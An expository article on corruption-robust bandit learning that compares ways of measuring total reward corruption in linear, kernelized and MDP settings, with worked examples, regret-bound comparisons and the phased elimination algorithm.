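# How to measure the amount of corruption in linear bandits, kernelized bandits and Markov decision processes

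## The learning problems and what it means to corrupt them

A bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice with incomplete information. A learner plays T rounds. In round t it picks one action a_t from a given set and observes a reward equal to the action's true expected reward μ(a_t) plus random noise that averages to zero. It does not see the rewards it would have received from the other actions. Researchers use the model to choose which advertisement to show, which restaurant to recommend or which settings to try on a robot.

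Corruption-robust learning studies problems in which a person or a fault alters some of the observed rewards. Its theorems depend on the corruption level, usually written C. Papers measure C in different ways, so two guarantees with the same formula can differ greatly in strength.

The usual yardstick for a learner is regret, the expected reward it gave up by not playing the best action a* from the start:

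Regret = Σ_t [μ(a*) − μ(a_t)], summed over t = 1, …, T.

A learner that always picks an action 0.1 worse than the best has a regret of 0.1T after T rounds. If the learner instead gradually finds the best action, its regret grows more slowly than T, typically like √T, so its average regret per round goes to zero.

### Where the corruption model comes from

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced the corrupted problem for K unrelated actions, or arms. One of its examples is click fraud. A platform earns money when visitors click on an advertisement, but a competitor's bot repeatedly triggers the advertisement without clicking, so that it looks unpopular. All but a few page views are genuine and follow a stable pattern.

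In each round of their model, the learner first assigns a probability to each arm, and a reward is then drawn at random for every arm. An adversary sees these rewards, the history and the learner's probabilities, but not which arm the learner will draw, and can change any of the rewards. The learner then draws an arm and sees that arm's reward after any change. The corruption in a round is the largest change to any arm's reward, and C is an upper bound on the sum of these amounts over all rounds.

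A small C can cause large regret. Active Arm Elimination, a standard algorithm for the uncorrupted problem, plays the arms in turn and permanently drops an arm once its average reward falls clearly behind another's. The adversary can make it drop the best arm by corrupting on the order of log T early rounds, and the algorithm then incurs regret in every remaining round.

Lykouris and colleagues computed regret on the corrupted rewards. In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019) used the true means instead, arguing that in a case like click fraud, the learner's performance on the fraudulent rewards doesn't matter. From here on, regret refers to uncorrupted rewards unless stated otherwise.

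Under the 2018 definition of corruption, the choice between the two kinds of reward matters little while C is small. Switching between them changes the best action's total and the learner's total by at most C each, so the regret changes by at most 2C. This argument requires C to count changes to the best action as well as the played one. If C counts only changes to the played action, an adversary can raise the reward of some unplayed action in every round without adding to C, and the two regrets can then differ by order T.

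Regret on the true rewards and regret on the corrupted rewards also differ when C is of order T. Gupta and colleagues give an example with two arms whose rewards are 0 and 1, and an adversary who swaps the rewards with probability ½ in each round. The learner cannot tell the arms apart, so its expected regret on the true rewards is proportional to T. The arms have the same average corrupted reward, so there is almost no regret on the corrupted rewards.

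### Linear and contextual bandits

A learner with thousands of actions cannot try each one often enough, so it needs an assumption that links them. In a linear bandit, each action is a vector a of d numbers, and its true expected reward is a·θ, the inner product with an unknown vector θ. If d = 10, the learner has to estimate only ten numbers even with ten thousand actions, and a reward observed on one action carries information about every action that is not perpendicular to it. The dimension d has the role that K has for unrelated arms.

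θ stays fixed in the stochastic version, while in the adversarial version an opponent may pick a new vector θ_t each round, and regret compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. Any corruption is in addition to the changes in θ_t, which are not corruption themselves because a_t·θ_t is still the true reward and still counts in the regret.

In the contextual version, the action set A_t can change from round to round, as when a news site has a different list of articles to choose from for each visitor. The learner can't be compared with a single fixed action, because the best article today may be missing tomorrow. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) instead compares the learner with the rule that knows θ and picks the best action in A_t each round.

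### Kernelized bandits and information gain

A kernelized bandit replaces the linear function with a smooth one. An action is a point x in a region of d-dimensional space, and its true expected reward is f(x) for an unknown function f. A kernel k(x, x′) describes how closely the values of f at two points are related. The squared exponential kernel, for instance, equals exp(−r²/2l²) for points at distance r, so it is near 1 when r is much smaller than the length l and near 0 when r is much larger. Each kernel has an associated space of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), with its own norm. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) explains that this norm measures smoothness with respect to the kernel, with a smaller norm meaning a smoother function. Theorems assume that the norm of f is at most some constant B. With the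 kernel k(x, x′) = x·x′, the problem is a linear bandit.

The function spaces of the usual kernels have infinitely many dimensions, so counting dimensions does not show how much there is to learn. Information gain does that job. It is the reduction in uncertainty about f that a set of noisy observations brings, and γ_T is the most that any T observations can bring:

γ_T = max ½ ln det(I + K/λ),

where K here is the T × T table of kernel values between the chosen points, λ is the noise variance in the model, and the maximum runs over all choices of T points. Two extreme cases give a feel for the scale, with λ = 1 and T = 10,000. Observing the same point 10,000 times yields ½ ln(10,001), about 4.6. Observing 10,000 points whose values have nothing to do with each other yields 5,000 · ln 2, about 3,466, because every observation is news.

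The usual kernels fall in between. According to *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny, 2020), γ_T grows no faster than (log T)^(d+1) for the squared exponential kernel. For the rougher Matérn kernels, it grows as T^(d/(2ν+d)) up to logarithmic factors, where ν is a smoothness parameter. In the regret bounds of Srinivas and colleagues, γ_T appears where d does in linear bounds.

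### Episodic Markov decision processes

In an episodic Markov decision process (MDP), each round is an episode of H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step the learner is in a state s, picks an action a, collects a reward with mean σ(s, a) and moves to a next state drawn from the distribution p(·|s, a), called the transition kernel. A policy specifies an action for every state at every step, and its value is its expected total reward over the episode. Regret is the sum, over T episodes, of the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner used. Wei and colleagues scale the reward of each step to lie between 0 and 1/H, so that values lie between 0 and 1. The more common convention allows a reward of up to 1 at each step, which makes regret H times larger.

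A value function V assigns to each state the reward that the learner can still expect from there. The Bellman operator 𝒯 takes the value function for the next step and returns, for each state and action, the immediate expected reward plus the expected value of the next state:

(𝒯V)(s, a) = σ(s, a) + Σ_s′ p(s′|s, a) V(s′).

Suppose an action gives a reward of 0.1 and leads with probability 0.75 to a state with value 0.8 and with probability 0.25 to a state with value 0.4. Then (𝒯V)(s, a) = 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.8. An attacker who swaps the two probabilities lowers this to 0.6 without changing any reward. Unlike in bandits, the attacker in an MDP can replace p as well as σ, so a measure of corruption has to put both kinds of change on one scale.

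Total variation distance is the standard measure of how far a probability distribution has moved. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome, which equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. For the swap above, it is ½(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, which is also the drop in the probability of reaching the better state.

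### The corruption function

For bandits of every kind, one function per round describes the attack. The corruption function ε_t(a) is the amount by which the expected observed reward of action a in round t differs from its true expected reward. In the linear case Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, write the observation as

observed reward = a_t·θ_t + ε_t(a_t) + noise.

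The function ε_t need not be linear in a or have any other regular form. Its domain is the set A_t in a contextual bandit and a continuous region in a kernelized bandit.

Defining a corruption level requires reducing the function ε_t to a single number per round. Suppose T = 10,000 and an attacker lowers the reward of one action by 0.5 in every round, while the learner plays that action in only 100 rounds. Summing the largest |ε_t(a)| in each round gives a corruption level of 5,000, while summing the size of the change to the played action gives 50. Another attacker might wait to see the learner's choice and lower the reward only in those 100 rounds. The learner would observe the same rewards as under the first attack, yet it seems odd to call this second attack a corruption of 5,000. A third attacker lowers the reward of every action by 0.5 in every round. Both measures then give 5,000,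 even though the ranking of the actions has not changed. The corruption level measures the size of the attacker's changes, which can be much larger than the harm they cause.

Corruption in each round can be measured by the largest change to any action's reward or by the change to the reward of the action played. If an attack targets one of two arms and the learner plays both equally often, the two measures differ by a factor of 2. With 100 actions played equally often, the factor is 100, and it grows further once the learner stops playing the attacked action. This is why the choice of measure rarely came up for problems with a few arms but became pressing for linear and kernelized ones. In the kernelized bandit literature, overlapping groups of authors have used both measures and written both as C. *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett,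 2020) uses the largest change anywhere in the region, while *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits* (Bogunovic, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses only the change at the point played.

Structure also lets each unit of corruption affect more of the learner's estimates. The learner uses a reward at one point to revise its estimates at similar points, so a single false reward can distort many of them, as the 2020 paper points out.

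Papers also differ in when the adversary acts. The 2018 adversary commits before the learner draws its action. In *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026), the adversary sees both the drawn action and its uncorrupted noisy reward before choosing the corruption. A corruption function can still describe an attacker who reacts to the action because, as Liu and colleagues observe, such an attacker could equally choose a corruption ε_t(a) for every possible action in advance and apply the one that matches the action drawn.

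A smaller difference is that the function ε_t compares expected rewards, whereas the 2018 model measures changes to the realized, noisy reward. Corruption measured the second way is therefore, on average, at least as large. For example, if an attacker adds or subtracts 0.2 with equal probability, ε_t = 0, but the 2018 model counts 0.2 of corruption per round.

### How to read a regret bound

For linear bandits with a fixed θ, where C counts changes to the played action only, Liu and colleagues list Õ(d√T + dC) as the best achievable regret. The first term is the regret without corruption, which comes from learning the d unknown entries of θ from noisy data. The second is the regret that corruption adds. With d = 10, T = 1,000,000 and C = 1,000, each term is 10,000, so the total is 20,000, or 0.02 per round.

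The tilde in Õ omits logarithmic factors and the O omits constants, and both can be large. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, which is more than d in the example. The algorithm of Gupta and colleagues has a constant of 1,024 in its schedule, and its first phase alone takes about 123,000 rounds when there are ten arms, a million rounds in total and a failure probability of 1%. Bounds in this notation show how regret scales with d, T and C, but they don't reliably predict the regret of a particular run.

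The corruption term dC is additive: it joins the clean regret by a plus sign and does not grow with T. A multiplicative term has C multiplying some power of T. Wei and colleagues set their bound for MDPs with a limited number of states, √T + C, beside earlier bounds in which C multiplies a power of T. Without the logarithms and the dependence on other quantities, the formulas give these values for a million episodes:

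| Bound, T = 1,000,000 | C = 0 | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √T + C | 1,000 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| √((1 + C)T) | 1,000 | 10,050 | 31,639 | 316,229 |
| (1 + C)√T + C² | 1,000 | 111,000 | vacuous | vacuous |

A regret bound is vacuous when it is at least as large as the largest possible regret. Values here lie between 0 and 1, so regret over a million episodes cannot exceed 1,000,000, and a bound of 2,001,000 is vacuous. The formula in the last row reaches this ceiling at C = 618. Wei and colleagues give the limit as C < √T, which agrees up to a constant factor. The middle row is also multiplicative and stays informative until C is nearly T, but its bound is much larger for small attacks.

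Additive bounds also become uninformative when C is large enough. If expected rewards in the linear example lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed T, and d√T + dC reaches T at C = 99,000, when the attacker has altered the played rewards by an average of about 0.1 per round. Lower bounds, which give the regret that no algorithm can avoid, cannot exceed T either, so Di and Gu state theirs only for the range in which the formula is at most of the order of T.

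## How to compute the total corruption of a run

Evaluating a bound such as Õ(d√T + dC) requires a value for C, the total corruption. The attacker's changes can be laid out in a grid with a row for each round t and a column for each action a. Each cell holds |ε_t(a)|, the size of the change to that action in that round, and one cell in each row belongs to the action the learner played. Corruption measures differ in which cells they include and how they combine them.

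### Five totals and a count

Liu and colleagues sort earlier work on linear bandits by five measures:

- Chosen-action total: C = Σ_t |ε_t(a_t)|
- Worst-action total: C∞ = Σ_t max_a |ε_t(a)|
- Squared chosen-action total: C_sq = √(T · Σ_t ε_t(a_t)²)
- Squared worst-action total: C_sq,∞ = √(T · Σ_t max_a ε_t(a)²)
- Uniform total: C_ms = T · max_t,a |ε_t(a)|

Here is a run of four rounds with two actions:

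| Round | Change to action 1 | Change to action 2 | Action played | Change to played action | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last two columns sum to C = 0.8 and C∞ = 1.4. The squares of the changes to the played action sum to 0.40, so C_sq = √(4 × 0.40) ≈ 1.26. The squares of the largest changes sum to 0.76, so C_sq,∞ = √(4 × 0.76) ≈ 1.74. The largest cell in the grid is 0.6, so C_ms = 4 × 0.6 = 2.4.

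The factor T under the root puts the squared totals on the same scale as the plain sums. Wei and colleagues point out that a plain sum is T times the average of the per-round amounts, while a squared total is T times their root mean square. Squaring gives large changes more weight. One change of 0.5 adds as much to the sum of squares as a hundred changes of 0.05, but the hundred changes add ten times as much to the plain sum.

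The uniform total comes from work on misspecified models, where there may be no attacker. If the true rewards are only approximately linear, a learner that assumes a linear model sees the same observations as it would in a linear problem corrupted by the model's error. When that error is at most 0.005 for every action, C_ms is at most 0.005T.

A simpler measure is the number of corrupted rounds. Gupta and colleagues first describe an adversary who can corrupt at most C of the T rounds, then switch to the sum of the per-round maxima. One can count the rounds in which any reward changed or just those in which the played action's reward changed. In the small run above, these counts are three and two. If no change exceeds 1, C∞ is at most the first count and C is at most the second. The count can greatly overstate the corruption, since an error of 0.0001 in each of 10,000 rounds gives a count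 of 10,000 but a C of 1.

Papers use the letter C for different measures of corruption. Lykouris and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues and *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) use it for the worst-action total. *Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) uses it for a limit on the chosen-action total. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) uses C for the chosen-action total and C′ for the worst-action total. Wei and colleagues write Cᵃ and Cʳ, where the superscripts stand for "arithmetic" and "root mean square". For bandits, both use the largest change over all actions, so they correspond to C∞ and C_sq,∞.

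### Why the totals are ordered

The five totals always satisfy

C ≤ C∞ ≤ C_sq,∞ ≤ C_ms and C ≤ C_sq ≤ C_sq,∞.

Let x_t be the absolute change to the played action in round t, and let m_t be the largest absolute change to any action in that round. The maximum includes the played action, so x_t ≤ m_t. Summing over the rounds gives C ≤ C∞, and summing the squares gives C_sq ≤ C_sq,∞.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds a plain sum by a squared total, since it gives (Σ_t x_t)² ≤ T · Σ_t x_t². It holds because the right side minus the left equals the sum of (x_s − x_t)² over all pairs of rounds, which cannot be negative. Taking square roots gives C ≤ C_sq, and the same argument with m_t gives C∞ ≤ C_sq,∞. If M is the largest m_t, then T · Σ_t m_t² ≤ T²M², so C_sq,∞ ≤ TM = C_ms.

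The proof also shows that a plain sum equals its squared version only if the change has the same size in every round. A lower-bound construction in *Best-of-Both-Worlds FTRL for Linear Bandits* (2026) meets this condition because it shifts the parameter vector by the same amount in every round. The largest effect on any action is Δ/2 − 1/(8√T), where Δ is the smallest gap between the best action and any other. For Δ = 0.1 and T = 10,000, this effect is 0.04875, so C∞, C_sq,∞ and C_ms all equal 487.5.

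When the changes are uneven, C_sq can be much larger than C. If the attacker changes the played reward in n rounds, C_sq is at least C√(T/n), and it equals this when all n changes are the same size. If no change exceeds 1, then x_t² ≤ x_t, so C_sq is at most √(CT). With C = 50 and T = 10,000, C_sq therefore lies between 50 and about 707. C∞ has no such upper limit, because an attacker can make large changes to actions that the learner never plays, so that C = 0 while C∞ is of order T.

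C∞ is larger than C_sq when the attacker makes big changes to rarely played actions, and smaller when a few rounds contain all the corruption.

The ordering lets a reader convert some bounds without a new proof. Because C∞ is at least as large as C, a regret bound of d√T + dC implies a bound of d√T + dC∞, but the converse does not hold. A published bound may also use a larger total than necessary. For example, Liu and colleagues cite two algorithms for linear contextual bandits with published bounds in C_sq,∞ and C_ms, and observe that minor changes to the proofs give bounds in C_sq.

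### Four patterns with the same C

The next table compares four patterns of corruption over T = 10,000 rounds with d = 16. The corruption terms are for linear bandits with a fixed action set and omit constants and logarithms. They multiply C by d and the other two totals by √d. These factors reflect how much a change to one action can distort the learner's estimates of the others, as the next section explains.

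| Pattern | C | C∞ | C_sq | dC | √d·C∞ | √d·C_sq |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One action is off by 0.5 in every round, and the learner plays it 100 times | 50 | 5,000 | 500 | **800** | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 2. All actions are off by 0.5 for 100 rounds | 50 | 50 | 500 | 800 | **200** | 2,000 |
| 3. All actions are off by 0.005 in every round | 50 | 50 | 50 | 800 | **200** | **200** |
| 4. The played action is off by 0.005 in every round, and an unplayed one by 0.5 | 50 | 5,000 | 50 | 800 | 20,000 | **200** |

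The first pattern is the example from the previous section, where C was 50 and C∞ was 5,000. The squared corruptions of the played action sum to 100 × 0.25 = 25, so C_sq = √(10,000 × 25) = 500. The other rows are computed the same way.

C is 50 in every row, so dC is the same for every pattern. Of the three terms, dC is the smallest for the first pattern, a persistent attack on an action that the learner seldom plays. The term √d·C∞ is the smallest for the second, which could be a short outage that spoils all rewards. It ties with √d·C_sq for the third, which is what a slightly wrong model looks like. The term √d·C_sq is the smallest for the fourth, which describes a model that is accurate for the actions the learner uses and poor elsewhere.

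The two remaining totals are less useful for telling the four rows apart. C_sq,∞ equals 5,000, 500, 50 and 5,000 in the four rows. A single change of 0.5 anywhere in the grid raises C_ms to 5,000, so C_ms is 5,000 in every row except the third, where it is 50.

All three bounds also contain the clean term d√T, which is 1,600 here, so reducing the corruption term from 800 to 200 lowers the whole bound only from 2,400 to 1,800. A corruption term of 20,000, however, makes the bound vacuous if expected rewards lie between −1 and 1, as Bogunovic and colleagues assume, because regret then cannot exceed 2T = 20,000.

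Which term is smallest depends on two ratios, C∞/C and C_sq/C. The term dC is smaller than √d·C∞ whenever C∞ is more than √d times C, or four times C in this example. If n of the learner's rounds have changes of equal size, then C_sq = C√(T/n), so √d·C_sq is smaller than dC once n exceeds T/d, or 625 rounds. These comparisons are between formulas, and a particular algorithm may satisfy only one of the three bounds.

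### Attackers who wait and attackers who plan

C and C∞ can be interpreted as two ways of measuring the total corruption in an attack or as limits on two kinds of attacker. Liu and colleagues show that both interpretations give the same guarantees.

An attacker who sees the learner's action a_t before changing its reward can make the same changes as one who plans a change for every action before the draw. The first attacker follows some rule g that depends on the earlier rounds and on a_t. The earlier rounds are known before the draw, so the second attacker can compute g for every action a and set ε_t(a) to the result. Both attackers then make the same change to the reward of a_t, and its size is |ε_t(a_t)|. Conversely, an attacker with a plan can wait for the draw and look up the entry for a_t.

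Therefore, in the previous section's example, the attacker who lowers an action's reward only when the learner plays it has the same corruption function as the attacker who lowers it in every round.

C∞ corresponds to an attacker who must choose a limit on the size of the change in each round before seeing the action. The limit must hold for every action, so the smallest one possible in round t is max_a |ε_t(a)|. C∞ is the sum of these smallest limits over all rounds.

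Some attackers also see the noise in the reward before they act, as in the models of Bogunovic and colleagues and of He and colleagues. The change these attackers make to the reward depends on the noise as well as the action, but averaging the change over the noise still gives a function ε_t(a). The rest of the change averages to zero and acts as additional noise.

Liu and colleagues call C the strong measure and C∞ the weak one, after the two attackers. In *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024) instead call the attacker who commits just before each draw "medium", and use "weak" for one who ignores everything that happens during the run.

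The equivalence is between two descriptions of the same total, so it does not make C and C∞ interchangeable. Wang and colleagues warn that C ≤ C∞ does not mean the two models differ only slightly. In their example, an attacker lowers the reward of the best arm below the mean of the runner-up each time the learner plays the best arm. The total corruption can be as small as order log T, or some power of T below 1, depending on the algorithm. To do the same, an attacker who must commit before the draw has to corrupt the best arm in all T rounds, which brings the total to order T. For K unrelated arms and a known corruption budget, they find that corruption adds regret of order KC when the attacker acts after the draw and of order C∞ when it acts before.

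### The same attack on different learners

C and C_sq depend on which actions the learner plays. In the first pattern above, the attacker lowers one action by 0.5 in all 10,000 rounds. A learner that plays this action 100 times has C = 50 and C_sq = 500. A learner that plays it 2,000 times has C = 1,000 and C_sq ≈ 2,236, and one that never plays it has C = 0. C∞ is 5,000 for all three. The first two learners face the same attack, but with d = 16, a corruption term of dC is 800 for the first and 16,000 for the second.

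For this reason, C in theorems is usually a budget, a limit the attacker cannot exceed whatever the learner does. With a budget of 50, the attacker in this example would have to stop after 100 changes, and the second learner would see true rewards in its other 1,900 plays of the attacked action. Two learners with the same budget may therefore face different attacks.

Even C∞ can vary with the learner if the attacker reacts to earlier rounds. In Gupta and colleagues' model, the corruption level is a random variable that depends on the rewards and on the learner's random choices. Their main bound uses the value of C∞ in the actual run, while their bound on average regret uses its expected value.

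If the learner makes no random choices, the attacker can reduce C∞ to C. The attacker predicts a_t from the earlier rounds and plans a change of zero for every other action, as in one of the proofs in Liu et al. The first pattern then has a C∞ of 50 instead of 5,000, and the learner sees the same rewards. A bound on C∞ therefore restricts the attacker more than the same bound on C only if the learner's choices are unpredictable.

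The budget needed to mislead a learner also depends on the learner. Bogunovic and colleagues prove this for two actions in two dimensions. If a learner guarantees regret of at most R without corruption, where R ≤ T/16, then there is a problem in which a chosen-action budget of 2R forces its regret to be of order T.

A learner with low regret rarely checks actions that look bad. Imagine two worlds in which action 1 has an expected reward of 0.5. Action 2 has an expected reward of 0.25 in the first world and 0.75 in the second. In the first world, each play of action 2 adds 0.25 to the regret, so a learner with regret at most R plays it at most 4R times. In the second world, an attacker subtracts 0.5 from the reward whenever the learner plays action 2. The learner then observes the same rewards as in the first world and again plays action 2 at most 4R times, so the total corruption is at most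 2R. But the learner's regret now grows by 0.25 each time it plays action 1.

With T = 10,000 and R = 500, the attacker uses a total corruption of at most 1,000 and causes a regret of at least 2,000. With R = 100, a total corruption of at most 200 causes a regret of at least 2,400. Misleading the learner with the better guarantee on clean data takes less corruption. If the attacker plans the same attack in advance, C∞ is 5,000 in both cases.

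Because C depends on which actions the learner plays, a learner with low regret can also have low C. Liu and colleagues study models whose error on each action is at most ρ times that action's gap, the difference between the best action's true reward and its own. Such a model is exact for the best action but may be inaccurate for bad ones. Adding up the errors over the actions played gives C ≤ ρ · Regret. With ρ = 0.05 and a regret of 1,000, C is at most 50.

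If each action's error is at most ρ times its gap, the total corruption C is at most ρ · Regret, leaving aside the small difference between regret on the true rewards and regret on the linear model's rewards. Suppose that regret is at most A + B·C, where A is the clean regret and B is the factor in front of C. Regret is then at most A + Bρ · Regret, so if Bρ ≤ ½, it is at most 2A. Liu and colleagues use a more careful version of this argument to show that linear bandits tolerate errors with ρ up to the order of 1/(d log T) and still achieve a regret of about d√T. A bound that uses the uniform total would not show this tolerance, because that total would be of order ρT if some action had a gap near 1.

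### Clipping limits what one absurd value can count for

None of the five formulas limits the size of a single change. If an attacker or a broken sensor reports a reward of −1,000,000 in one round, C is about 1,000,000 and every bound is too large to be useful. A learner that knows the range of uncorrupted rewards can prevent this by replacing any reward outside that range with the nearest value inside it (clipping).

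Di and Gu assume that expected rewards and noise both lie between −1 and 1, so a clean observation lies between −2 and 2. After the learner clips observations to this interval, the clean and corrupted observations differ by at most 4. Clipping also never moves a corrupted observation further from the clean one. The effective corruption in a round is therefore at most the smaller of |c_t| and 4, where c_t is the attacker's original change to the observation.

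If the clean observation was 1.5 and the report is −1,000,000, the learner clips the report to −2 and the effective change is 3.5. With d = 16 and no other corruption, dC falls from about 16 million to 56. Over 10,000 rounds, C_sq falls by the same factor to √(10,000 × 3.5²) = 350, so √d·C_sq is 1,400, which is still larger than dC. Even after clipping, C_ms is 35,000, because it multiplies the largest change by the number of rounds.

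With clipping, the number of corrupted rounds also gives an upper bound on C. In Di and Gu's setting, an attacker who alters 100 observations adds at most 400 to C, however extreme the altered values are. Liu and colleagues assume that ε_t(a) lies between −1 and 1, and Lykouris and colleagues require corrupted rewards to stay between 0 and 1.

Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, requires a wider interval. For expected rewards between 0 and 1, Wei and colleagues extend the range by c′ log(1/δ) on both sides, where c′ is a constant and δ is the accepted probability of error. An uncorrupted reward almost never falls outside this interval, so a value beyond it is very probably corrupt. The largest possible change per round then grows with log(1/δ), which changes the bound only by a logarithmic factor.

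Clipping rewards to an interval that is too narrow adds corruption even without an attacker. Suppose that an action has an expected reward of 0.9 and noise of +0.3 or −0.3 with equal probability, so the learner observes 1.2 or 0.6. Clipping to the interval from 0 to 1 changes the 1.2 to 1 and lowers the average from 0.9 to 0.8. Over 10,000 plays of this action, clipping adds 1,000 to C.

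## How to compare bounds when the set of actions is fixed

The factors d and √d in the previous section's corruption terms say how much regret one unit of corruption can cause. For linear bandits with a fixed θ and a fixed set of actions, Liu and colleagues prove a regret bound of

Õ(d√T + min{dC, √d·C∞}).

One unit of the chosen-action total C can therefore increase regret by up to d, while one unit of the worst-action total C∞ can increase it by up to √d. Both factors come from the same estimate of θ and depend on how far a single false reward can move it.

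### Randomized phased elimination

The algorithm behind this bound divides the run into epochs, each twice as long as the one before. It starts with all the actions and, at the end of each epoch, removes those that look clearly worse than the current best.

An epoch of m rounds starts with a G-optimal design, a probability distribution p over the remaining actions that covers all directions well. Let G be the d × d matrix Σ_a p(a)·a·aᵀ. The random error in the estimated reward of a is of order √(aᵀG⁻¹a/m), and aᵀG⁻¹a is large when few draws cover the direction of a. A G-optimal design keeps aᵀG⁻¹a at most d for every remaining action.

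Suppose 99 actions in two dimensions point almost exactly along the first axis and one points along the second. If the learner draws all 100 equally often, aᵀG⁻¹a is about 100 for the lone action. A G-optimal design gives the lone action about half of the draws, which makes aᵀG⁻¹a about 2 for every action.

In each round of the epoch, the learner draws a fresh action a_t from p and observes a reward r_t. At the end it computes

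θ̂ = (1/m) Σ_t G⁻¹ a_t r_t.

Without corruption, θ̂ equals θ on average. The sum contains only rewards from the current epoch, so earlier false rewards do not affect it.

The learner then removes every action whose estimated reward a·θ̂ trails the highest estimate by more than

8√(d·log(|A|T/δ)/m) + 2Z/m,

where |A| is the number of actions and δ is the accepted probability of failure. The first term allows for noise and the second for corruption. Z is an input, which the learner sets to dC or √d·C∞.

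With d = 16 and a budget of C = 50, Z is 800 and the corruption allowance is 1,600/m. The allowance falls to 0.1 when the epoch has 16,000 rounds. If the learner is instead given that C∞ is at most 50, Z is 200 and 4,000 rounds are enough.

### How far one false reward can move the estimate

The estimated reward of an action b is b·θ̂, which is the average of w(a_t)·r_t over the epoch, with w(a) = bᵀG⁻¹a. The number w(a) is the weight of a reward on action a in the estimate for b. Corruption shifts this estimate by

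(1/m) Σ_t w(a_t)·ε_t(a_t).

If the learner draws a from p, the average of w(a)² is bᵀG⁻¹b, which is at most d under this design, so a typical weight is at most about √d. No weight exceeds d, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives |w(a)| ≤ √(bᵀG⁻¹b) · √(aᵀG⁻¹a) ≤ d.

An attacker who sees the action before changing its reward can choose to corrupt rounds with large weights. Each unit of corruption then shifts the estimate by up to d/m, so a total corruption of C shifts it by at most dC/m.

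An attacker who fixes the size of the change before the draw cannot choose the weight that multiplies it. If the largest change in round t is e_t, the expected shift from that round is at most e_t/m times the average of |w(a)|. This average is at most the root mean square of w(a), so the expected shift is at most √d·e_t/m. Summing over rounds bounds the total expected shift by √d·C∞/m. The actual shift differs from this expectation because the draws are random, but the noise allowance in the threshold covers the difference.

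For example, take d = 16 and let the actions be all 65,536 vectors whose entries are +¼ or −¼. Drawing them equally often is a G-optimal design. The weight w(a) is then the number of entries in which a and b agree minus the number in which they differ, so it lies between −16 and 16. Its average absolute value is 3.14, a little below √16 = 4. An attacker who commits before the draw gets an average shift of 3.14/m per unit of corruption. An attacker who sees the draw first can corrupt rewards only when the weight is at least 8 in absolute value, which happens in about 8% of rounds.

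The difference between the two attackers can be even larger. If the actions are 16 perpendicular unit vectors, the weight is 16 for b and 0 for the other actions, and the learner draws b in one round out of 16. A waiting attacker shifts the estimate by 16/m per unit of corruption, and a committed one by 1/m on average. This is the same problem as 16 unrelated arms, and the figures agree with the terms KC and C∞ that the previous section gave for K arms. The factor √d is thus a worst case over action sets, and some sets have a smaller factor.

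The third corruption term in the previous section's table, √d·C_sq, follows from the same formula. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the rounds instead of the distribution bounds the shift by (1/m)·√(Σ_t w(a_t)²)·√(Σ_t ε_t(a_t)²). The squared weights sum to at most about md, so the shift is at most about √d/m times the epoch's C_sq. This argument holds even if the attacker chooses the corruption after the learner draws its action.

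### From the estimate to the regret

Let E = 4√(d·log(|A|T/δ)/m) + Z/m. With high probability, the estimated reward of every remaining action is within E of its true reward. The learner removes an action if its estimate is more than 2E below the highest estimate. It keeps the best action, because the two estimates being compared are each off by at most E. Any other action that it keeps is at most 4E worse than the best one.

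The next epoch has 2m rounds, so the corruption part of E adds at most 2m × 4Z/m = 8Z to its regret, regardless of m. There are at most about log T epochs, so corruption adds regret of order Z·log T in total. The regret from the noise part grows with √m, so most of it comes from the last few epochs, and the total is about √(dT·log(|A|T/δ)).

When the set of actions is very large or infinite, Liu and colleagues run the algorithm on a grid of at most T^d actions. The logarithm of T^d is d·log T, so the √(dT) term in the bound becomes d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

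Õ notation hides substantial factors. With the 65,536 actions above, a million rounds and δ = 1%, the run has 12 epochs. If Z = dC = 800, corruption can add up to 8 × 800 × 11 = 70,400 to the regret bound after the first epoch, which Õ notation shortens to dC, or 800. The notation is still useful for comparing bounds, because the same factor of 88 applies to Z = dC and Z = √d·C∞.

### Attacks that no learner can avoid

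Regret must grow at least linearly with either total, even in one dimension. Bogunovic and colleagues show this with an example where the actions are 1 and −1 and θ is either 1 or −1. An attacker who sets all rewards to zero for C rounds hides the sign of θ, so for one of the two signs the learner has regret of at least C in those rounds.

The lower bound of order dC uses d perpendicular unit vectors as actions, with no noise. One action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0. Whenever the learner plays the good action, the attacker lowers its reward to 0, until the corruption budget C runs out.

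With d = 16 and C = 50, the learner sees only zeros until it has played the good action more than 50 times. After 400 rounds, it has played at least eight of the 16 actions fewer than 50 times each. If the good action is one of these, the regret is at least 351. Knowing C does not help, because the learner still cannot tell which action to keep trying.

This example does not give a large lower bound in terms of C∞. Against a learner that draws its actions at random, an attacker who commits in advance has to lower the good action's reward in all 400 rounds, so C∞ is 400, which is more than 351.

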